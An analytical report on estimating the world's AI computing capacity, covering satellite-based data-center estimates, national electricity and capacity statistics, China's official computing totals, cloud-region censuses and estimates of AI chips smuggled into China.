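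On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the computing power at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it changed its assumptions about the chips there. The earlier estimate assumed Ascend 910Cs, while the new one assumed a mix that included older 910Bs, newer 950PRs and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. The estimate of the campus's electrical power hardly changed, falling from 199 to 197 megawatts.

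### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For the 83.3 megawatts in the example, the range is about 60 to 117 megawatts. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the 90 percent interval spans a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The evidence for this accuracy is encouraging but limited. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

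The factor of 1.4 also excludes uncertainty about which chips the facility contains. If the facility in the example could contain either H100s or B300s, its computing power could be from about 40,000 to 139,000 H100e.

### Amazon's campus in Indiana

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is difficult to measure with this method because Amazon cools the buildings mostly with outside air, so they have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI has to estimate the campus's capacity from the number of finished buildings.

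Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings in operation from June 2025, with 398 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At about 0.66 H100e per Trainium2, that is roughly 455,000 Trainium2 chips, or 65,000 per building. In October the head of Amazon's cloud business said that "about 500,000" chips were running in Indiana, which is about 10 percent more than this estimate.

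By 23 December four more buildings appeared to be in use. Their roofs had been complete for over seven months, and their generators and roof chimneys looked finished. Epoch AI estimates 714,000 Trainium2s, or 471,000 H100e, based on eleven buildings with 65,000 chips each. The estimate's 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

The October figure supports the estimate for the first seven buildings, but the two may not be independent, because Epoch AI cites the statement in its timeline and may have used it to set the number of chips per building. It is also unclear which sites Amazon was counting. Amazon announced nearly half a million Trainium2s for Project Rainier, a cluster it described as spread across multiple data centers. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, cites an unnamed source who placed the cluster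 in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. If the half million covered all three states, Indiana had fewer, and even 455,000 may be too high.

Amazon has not said how many Trainium2 chips it had in Indiana in December. Its forecast of more than a million by the end of 2025 covered the chips running Anthropic's Claude models at all sites. A total of 714,000 in Indiana is possible given Amazon's later count of 1.4 million overall, but it would mean that about half of them were on one campus.

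Other disclosures support the power assumptions. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that Project Rainier needed roughly a gigawatt for a potential 1,300 quintillion operations per second. That is the rated speed of about a million Trainium2s, so each would need about a kilowatt. Epoch AI's figures imply 0.88 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or 1.05 kilowatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a planned total of 2.2 gigawatts for 30 buildings, or 73 megawatts each, compared with about 68 in Epoch AI's estimate. These figures don't show whether the four newer buildings were full in December. The estimated increase of about 260,000 chips since October depends on how Epoch AI interpreted those buildings' roofs, chimneys and generators.

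### Huawei's campus in Horinger

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area of Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the campus is used for AI.

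The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye excluded this zone because its cooling seemed too sparse for modern AI servers, which tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. The South and West zones each had two apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. The cooling model gave an estimate of 286 megawatts of IT power for these four buildings.

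Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Water vapor appeared above a cooling tower in one image, and in others some of the fans had colored "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning. Cars were also parked outside one building. The fourth building showed no such signs. According to a local government announcement, a filing for its finished construction was completed around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for server installation.

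Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the resulting timeline:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026, estimated | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028, estimated | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The first four buildings in the table add up to 216 megawatts, not 286. The difference appears to come from empty racks, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent. That rate applies to the whole Horinger New Area, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If the three operating buildings were full, their total would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

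Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were installed from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that four months passed between sale and use. They assigned a mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs to the first building and only 910Cs to the others. They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation. At about 0.76 H100e per 910C, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This interval is much wider than the one for IT power alone.

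They also checked whether Huawei could have supplied so many chips. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the Horinger campus would have needed about 11 percent of them. That is plausible, but outside estimates of Huawei's sales differ widely. If Huawei had sold half as many, the campus would have needed about 22 percent.

Horinger has an estimated 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. This estimate compares Horinger's 81,000 H100e with the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in August 2026. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1,475,000, the share is 5.5 percent. Uncertainty about Horinger alone gives the August comparison a range of 3 to 13 percent, so the exact percentage is much less certain than the conclusion that Horinger is far smaller.

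Colossus 2 had nearly 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, mainly because it had more electrical power. It had 946 megawatts of IT power in August, 5.6 times Horinger's 170. It also had about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt, because its Nvidia chips are more efficient than Horinger's Huawei chips.

The planned sixth building would do little to close the gap. It would reportedly have room for 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill 76 percent of that space with its Ascend 950DT chips. On these assumptions, the campus would have twice its present electrical power by early 2028 but only about 74 percent more computing power. One report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a second phase, which Huawei has not confirmed.

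Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's Wuhu campus, although the database had already cut its current estimate to 53,000 H100e. The other is the data-center company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100e.

### What images miss

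An image of a leased building does not show who owns the computers inside. Ownership matters even for an estimate by location, because Epoch AI infers the type of chip from the owner. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the chip owner and user at a Cedar Rapids site run by the data-center company QTS. The same day, it lowered the site's projected computing power from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e, replacing some of the newer Rubin chips in its forecast with B300s.

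Leasing is especially common in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's completed data-center capacity and rents nearly all of that share. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the building-level data behind this estimate. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner of the chips at the VNET campus in Ulanqab but labels this speculative.

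Buildings may also be partly empty. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and they trace this mismatch to an industry that originally built for many small customers. A turning fan shows that some equipment is running, but a building can need cooling long before all its racks are full. Analysts could also make the opposite error and miss a small AI cluster in one hall of an older building with modest cooling equipment.

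Small data centers are easy to miss because they attract less attention from journalists and are harder to recognize in satellite images. Yet fifty 20-megawatt sites have as much capacity as a one-gigawatt campus, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

The available documents also vary by country, and within the United States by local government. At Abilene, Epoch AI could compare six estimates of power. At Horinger, it relied mainly on cooling equipment and took a few details from company and local-government documents. Where permits are not public, analysts can still measure finished buildings but have little evidence of what will be built next.

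Outsiders may find it hard to reproduce the first step of the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public methodology does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. Epoch AI's formulas are easy to repeat, but the Fairwater error shows how much the estimates depend on recognizing the equipment correctly.

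### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the sites' capacity and the world total, which is estimated from chip sales, are both uncertain. The database then had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's capacity.

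Epoch AI does not give a coverage rate for each country. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The five largest are all American and together have about 4.9 million H100e.

The four Chinese sites discussed here (Horinger, Wuhu, the VNET campus and a smaller site in Ulanqab run by Envision) add up to about 305,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 1.1 million H100e from official Nvidia sales and Huawei. The four sites therefore have at most roughly 28 percent of China's stock, and probably much less, because the 1.1 million excludes smuggled chips and everything added in 2026.

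The selection rules also affect comparisons between countries. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the database more balanced. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so a country with many chips in older buildings will appear to have less computing power than it does.

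## National electricity statistics and government capacity figures

Databases of individual sites miss small and older data centers, which a national total should include. Analysts can start from three kinds of national total: estimates of data-center electricity use, industry counts of data-center power capacity, and official figures for computing power. Converting any of these into a number of chips usually adds more uncertainty than the total contains. For countries with little infrastructure, a census of cloud services can at least establish whether AI chips are present.

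### Estimating data-center electricity

Most countries' electricity statistics have no separate category for data centers, so the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, calculate their consumption from the equipment inside them. Ireland is an exception because its statistics office publishes metered figures for data centers.

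The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that the world's data centers consumed 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, based mainly on industry projections of server shipments. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Company disclosures help only a little. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, but the IEA had to infer Amazon's share from its water use.

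Berkeley Lab's latest estimate is that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start with shipment data from market research firms. They add up recent years' shipments to estimate the number of servers in use, assuming that a server with AI chips lasts five years. This gives 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. They multiply the number of each type by its average power, add storage and network equipment, and multiply the result by PUE.

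The average power of a server depends on how busy it is:

**average power = utilization × power when working + (1 − utilization) × power when idle**

In the model, an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. Training servers have an average utilization of 80 percent. Inference servers, which run trained models for users, reach only 20 percent by 2030, because operators need enough of them to meet demand in the busiest hours. If servers draw their full rated power while working, training servers average 84 percent of rated power and inference servers 36 percent.

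These assumptions rest mostly on interviews, and Smith and colleagues had almost no measurements of utilization to check them against. Some experts told them that idle servers in commercial AI data centers might draw 50 percent of rated power. Raising both idle power and utilization to 30 percent for inference increases the forecast for 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh without adding any servers. An analyst who attributed the additional 133 TWh to new hardware would therefore overestimate the number of servers.

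Because the model uses shipment data, its result is not independent evidence of the number of chips. Berkeley Lab lowered its estimates for 2023 and 2024 mainly because the market researchers had cut their figures for GPU shipments. Berkeley Lab also assumes that all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, are in the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Custom chips made up 27 percent of the roughly 7 million AI chips in the shipment data for 2024.

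### Conflicting country totals

The IEA expected China's data-center electricity consumption to grow by 175 TWh, or 170 percent, from 2024 to 2030, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. The same calculation gives about 64 TWh for Europe and 19 TWh for Japan. For the United States, REGlobal's *Energy for AI* reproduces an IEA figure of about 180 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's estimate.

Estimates for 2025 are further apart. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of that year's 2 percent growth in US electricity demand to data centers. That half is about 41 TWh, which would bring the US data-center total to between 220 and 235 TWh. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates 256 TWh for the United States and 74.4 TWh for China, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. McCarthy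 (2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body, puts the US figure at nearly 313 TWh, or nearly 40 percent of the world total.

| Estimate | Year | United States (TWh) | China (TWh) | World (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | 180 | about 103 | 415 |
| Berkeley Lab | 2024 | 192 | – | – |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 | 74 | – |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | 313 | – | about 800 |

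The Energy Institute's implied world total is about 65 percent higher than the IEA's 485 TWh for the same year. Differences in scope may explain part of the gap. Berkeley Lab, for example, leaves out cryptocurrency mining, and organizations can disagree about whether a company's server room is a data center. Comparisons between countries are just as uncertain. The United States uses 3.4 times as much data-center electricity as China according to the International Data Center Authority, but about 1.7 times as much according to the IEA.

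### From terawatt-hours to chips

An analyst who accepts one of these totals can convert it into a possible number of chips:

**chips = (annual electricity ÷ hours in the year) × AI share ÷ average facility power per chip**

Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, spread over the 8,784 hours of 2024, is an average of 21.9 gigawatts. The AI share has to be assumed, because the same building and electricity meter may serve both AI chips and ordinary servers. If the 4.2 million servers with AI chips in Berkeley Lab's count drew an average of 1 to 2 kilowatts each, they and their cooling used roughly 22 to 44 percent of the total.

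The IEA's growth estimates suggest an upper limit on electricity use by AI-focused data centers worldwide. The agency estimates that their use rose by 50 percent in 2025, while use by all data centers rose by about 70 TWh. Unless other data centers used less electricity than the year before, the AI-focused ones used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or 43 percent of the 2025 total. This limit is approximate for AI chips, since some of them are in ordinary data centers.

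The last input is the power per chip. An H100 needs up to about 1.8 kilowatts of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60 to 80 percent of that, and Berkeley Lab assumes it is as low as 36 percent for inference servers.

With an AI share of 33 percent and an average load of 55 percent, the result is 7.3 million H100s. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Values tried | Millions of H100s |
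|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 180 or 192 TWh | 6.8 or 7.3 |
| PUE | 1.45 or 1.145 | 6.0 or 7.6 |
| AI share | 22% or 44% | 4.9 or 9.7 |
| Average load | 80% or 36% | 5.0 or 11.1 |

Average load has the largest effect, closely followed by the AI share. Varying both gives a range from 3.3 to 14.8 million. Taking both values from Berkeley Lab's model would not narrow this range, because the calculation would only return the number of servers that went into the model.

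Even the middle estimate for the United States, 7.3 million H100e, is too high as a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole world had about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. The estimate is probably too high because many of the chips were older or weaker than H100s and used more electricity for the same amount of computing.

Annual electricity use also reflects the average stock of chips during the year, not the stock at year-end. If the stock triples over a year at a constant percentage rate, the average is only about 61 percent of the final level. Even a perfect conversion from that year's electricity use to chips would therefore give a number well below the stock in place that December.

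### Counts of megawatts and facilities

Market reports often give data-center capacity in megawatts instead of annual electricity use. Capacity is in one way a better guide to hardware, because it doesn't change when the servers are busier. But "capacity" can mean either the IT load a building can support or the grid connection its owner requested. Grid connections tend to be much larger than actual use because operators want spare capacity and fill their buildings gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use is about 50 percent of connection capacity. On that basis, US data centers, which had an average load of 21.9 gigawatts in 2024, had about 44 gigawatts of grid connections.

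Reports also differ in which data centers they count. The market research firm Omdia gave the IEA a count of installed and planned capacity that includes only commercial data centers, meaning those of the largest cloud companies and those that rent out space. The count excludes data centers that other companies and governments run for themselves.

Chinese officials count data-center capacity in standard racks, a 2.5-kilowatt unit that may not match a physical rack. China had 10.85 million of them in use at the end of June 2025, with an average PUE of 1.42, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). That is 27 gigawatts of IT capacity. The IEA's figures imply that China's data centers used 103 TWh in 2024, which at that PUE is an average IT load of 8.3 gigawatts, about 30 percent of that capacity. Growth over the few months between the two figures could not explain a threefold difference.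 Either much of the capacity was idle or the electricity estimate is too low.

Including proposals makes the figures far larger. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers would need 50 gigawatts, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak electricity demand. At 1.8 kilowatts per H100, 50 gigawatts could power about 28 million H100s, which would have more computing power than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

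Counts of facilities say even less about chips, because a small server hall and a gigawatt campus each count as one.

### China's official computing totals

China is unusual in publishing a national figure for AI computing. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports "intelligent computing" capacity in exaflops (10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second). The latest total, for the end of September 2026, is 2,592 exaflops, up 146 percent in a year, according to a report on a government press conference, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026).

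The target for 2030 is in the ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). One row of its table of indicators gives 1,590 exaflops for 2025 and 9,800 for 2030. The plan does not state the number format, without which the figures can't be converted into chips:

**H100e = exaflops × 10¹⁸ ÷ H100's operations per second in the same format**

An H100 performs about 990 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. The target is therefore about 9.9 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations and 4.95 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. It would also be 4.95 million if the ministry used 16-bit ratings that include the speedup from skipping zeros, which doubles the H100's advertised figure.

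The best evidence that the official capacity figures refer to 16-bit computing comes from another ministry plan. According to China Policy's summary, *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan*, the plan puts the country's capacity at 1,882 exaflops "of FP16", the usual 16-bit format. The Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the same number as the official total for the end of March 2026.

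Known chip supplies are also consistent with the ministry counting 16-bit operations. Its 1,590 exaflops for 2025 would then equal about 1.6 million H100e, compared with about 1.1 million from Huawei and Nvidia's official sales. Smuggled chips, at a third of the country's total, would raise the 1.1 million to about 1.65 million. The match may be a coincidence, since it is unclear whether the ministry's figure includes smuggled chips. At 8 bits, the ministry's total would equal only 0.8 million H100e, which is possible if it missed many chips. The figure cannot refer to ordinary 32-bit operations, because an H100 performs only 67 trillion of them per second and China would have needed nearly 24 million H100e, more than had been sold worldwide.

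The table converts the official series. The first figure comes from the Digital China Summit (2025), and the figure for September 2025 is calculated from the growth rate announced a year later.

| Date | Exaflops | Million H100e at 16 bits | Million H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
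| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 | 1.31 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.90 | 4.95 |

The increase in the last quarter of 2025 is suspiciously large. At 16-bit precision, the added 536 exaflops equal about 540,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year. Owners may have switched on many chips they had received earlier, or the ministry may have begun counting computing centers it had previously missed. In the second case, the 146 percent annual growth partly reflects better coverage.

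IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's capacity at 725.3 exaflops in 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025, according to 谷. Their 2024 estimate is consistent with the ministry's figure of 748 for March 2025, but the ministry's total for the end of 2025 is 53 percent above their forecast.

Counting the 2030 target as existing capacity would inflate the estimate of China's stock by a factor of 3.8. The target is also a poor forecast, because reaching it from the 2025 level requires growth of about 44 percent a year, far below the latest official rate of 146 percent. If the official rate held, China would pass 9,800 exaflops around March 2028.

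The official totals also measure capacity rather than use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, found that use varies widely among AI computing centers. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) singles out centers built by local governments and state-owned investors as having room for improvement.

### The census of cloud regions

Most governments publish nothing comparable, and many countries have too few data centers to show up clearly in trade or electricity data. In a method developed at the University of Oxford, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu instead look at what cloud companies offer for rent. These companies divide their services into regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centers in one area. They publicly list the chips available in each region so that customers know what they can rent.

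A paper on compute sovereignty, reposted in China as *人工智能计算主权*, covers nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. It examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found AI chips on offer in 132 of 225 cloud regions. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. The other 93 regions offered no AI chips, so a large cloud data center is not in itself evidence of AI compute.

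The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has adopted a similar measure of the cloud compute available in each country. According to *The geography of AI compute*, the measure also covers nine major providers and uses their websites and customer interfaces to record the types of AI chip in each region.

A listing is good evidence that a country has at least some chips of that type, because customers can order them, but it does not show how many. A region with 100 H100s and a region with 100,000 can have the same entry, so counting regions does not give a country's share of the world's compute.

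A country's absence from the census is weaker evidence, because the census omits nearly a third of the cloud market and the chips that companies, universities and governments keep for their own use. An analyst would need to check for imports, local cloud companies and public supercomputers before concluding that a country had no AI chips.

Electricity use can help set an upper limit on the number of AI chips in such places. The IEA estimates that data centers in Africa used less than 1 kilowatt-hour per person in 2024. For about 1.5 billion people, that is an average of at most 170 megawatts. Even if all of it had gone to AI, it could have powered only about 260,000 H100s at the lowest average load in the earlier table. The same calculation for the United States gives 34 million H100s, which is too high to be a useful limit because it is five times the computing power of the world's stock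 of AI chips at the time.

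## Smuggled and grey-market chips

No official source reports how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had also bought or made about 1.1 million H100e legally by then, so smuggled chips could account for about 20 to nearly 60 percent of its computing power.

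Analysts usually estimate an unrecorded flow by judging what share of the total the known cases represent. Epoch AI does this at two steps: diversion, when a chip leaves the legal supply chain, and resale, when a buyer in China obtains it. The evidence for diversion comes mostly from US indictments and investigative journalism. For resale, selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so sellers advertise them and journalists can interview the sellers. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same.

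### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which people allegedly diverted chips or chips went missing. It leaves out diversions known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up roughly 90 percent of the computing power:

| Case | Alleged chips | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
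| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50–100% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 0–100% |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | varies by case |

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but it also alleges that most of that company's orders went there, so Epoch AI assumes at least half did. Nobody has proved that any of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's known sites are in China, so the range assumed for the share there starts at zero.

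The estimated number of chips in the Supermicro case is probably too high, because it implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server. An H100 with its share of an eight-chip server cost about $30,000 to $41,000 in 2025, based on the prices in Epoch AI's own sales estimates, and Epoch AI assumes that half of the diverted chips were B200s, which cost more. At $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would have bought 62,500 chips.

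The known cases lead to a total in three steps:

**smuggled total = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the allegations ÷ detection rate**

Adding the midpoints of the ranges in the table to all the chips from the smaller cases gives a total of about 189,000 H100e that reached China. Epoch AI's median estimate for the accuracy of the allegations is 80 percent, which lowers the total to 151,000. Dividing that by its median detection rate of 24.5 percent gives 618,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a lower median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The difference may be partly because the simulation also discounts the smaller cases.

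Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), describes the known schemes as a minimum for total smuggling. Epoch AI calls its figure of 282,000 neither a minimum nor a maximum, which is the safer reading because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived.

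### The detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that belong to publicly known cases. Epoch AI gives two different 90% intervals for it, 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The model probably uses the footnote's range, because it fits the median of 0.245 given in the same footnote. The median of a log-normal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, and √(0.10 × 0.60) is 0.245. An upper end of 80 percent would give 0.28.

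The estimate depends on this rate more than on anything else. The table starts from the 151,000 H100e above and changes only the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.51 million |
| 24.5% | 618,000 |
| 60% | 252,000 |
| 80% | 189,000 |

If the inputs are log-normally distributed, the detection rate accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the diversion estimate.

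There is little direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of other offenses, which suggest that investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than many other illicit goods, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also trace the earlier shipments. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Cases can also take a long time to become public. The bureau stopped Supermicro's shipments to the company in the indictment long before prosecutors announced charges.

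A rate of 24.5 percent would mean that about 467,000 H100e went undetected. That is equivalent to five or six more schemes the size of the Supermicro case, or about 200 the size of the average smaller case. Five or six undiscovered schemes that large seem unlikely, since each would involve billions of dollars of servers. A large number of small and medium-sized schemes is easier to believe.

Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any error in the known cases. Each H100e that reached China in a known case adds about 3.3 H100e to the total (0.80 ÷ 0.245). The Megaspeed case adds nothing if none of the missing chips went to China, and about 360,000 H100e if all of them did.

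### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate uses a different calculation:

**smuggled chips per year = number of sellers × chips sold per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers**

The estimated number of sellers comes mainly from two newspaper investigations in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider one of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave numbers.

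Sales per seller are much more uncertain. Many sellers told the *Journal* that they handled dozens of chips a month, while one told the *Times* about a single order of 2,000. The model's 95% interval is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median is about 1,600, but a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700.

With about 75 sellers in 2024, the median volume per seller gives a total of about 118,000 chips, and the average gives 203,000. Which total is better depends on how closely the sellers' volumes vary together. If each seller's volume varies independently, large and small sellers balance out, and the total will be close to 203,000. If all of them sell the same unknown amount, the median total is 118,000, and its interval is proportionally as wide as the one for a single seller. Epoch AI's model is between these extremes because it includes both a market-wide component that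 all sellers share and variation among individual sellers.

Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the range for 2024 to between 144,000 and 247,000 chips. Epoch AI's final estimate for that year, which also uses the diversion evidence, is 169,000.

The model allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million of them through one company. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

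Some errors in this method would make the result too high. Grunewald and Fist note that most sellers interviewed in the press worked with multiple distributors. The calculation could therefore count a chip twice when one seller supplies another. Sellers also have a commercial reason to exaggerate their stock. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

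### Why averaging narrows the interval

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion. The final median is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The upper end is 5.5 times the lower end, compared with about nine times for diversion alone and ten times for resale alone.

The interval narrows because the average is extreme only when both draws are extreme in the same direction. If the draws are independent, the chance that both fall in the top 5 percent is one in 400, so a very high draw is usually averaged with a more ordinary one. The median rises because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging spreads the effect of these values over more of the results.

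A rough calculation with two independent log-normal distributions and 60 percent of the weight on diversion gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.5 million. The published result is therefore close to what full independence would produce.

The two sides are not fully independent, however. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. The *Financial Times* also repeatedly named Supermicro as a maker of servers on the black market, so some of the chips it described may be the ones that prosecutors say Supermicro employees diverted. Averaging suits two measurements with separate errors, such as readings from two scales. An analyst who thinks that one of the two models is right, but doesn't know which, should pool the draws instead. With the same weights, pooling gives a 90% interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million, which better describes the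 uncertainty.

The lower end matters because Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion estimate alone implies about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, extended that work to 2025. The table gives medians as Epoch AI reports them.

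| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e in 2024 | H100e in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025 is 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's is 47 percent higher. About half of the difference comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count and half from its more powerful mix, which has more H100s and H200s in 2024 and far more Blackwells in 2025. Tavenner cites an unnamed estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips for the same years. That could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which is a measure of computing power.

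The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 seller count and its range of sales per seller from CNAS, and the CNAS and ChinaTalk analysts gave feedback on its report. If the CNAS range for sales per seller is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion side of Epoch AI's analysis adds largely separate evidence.

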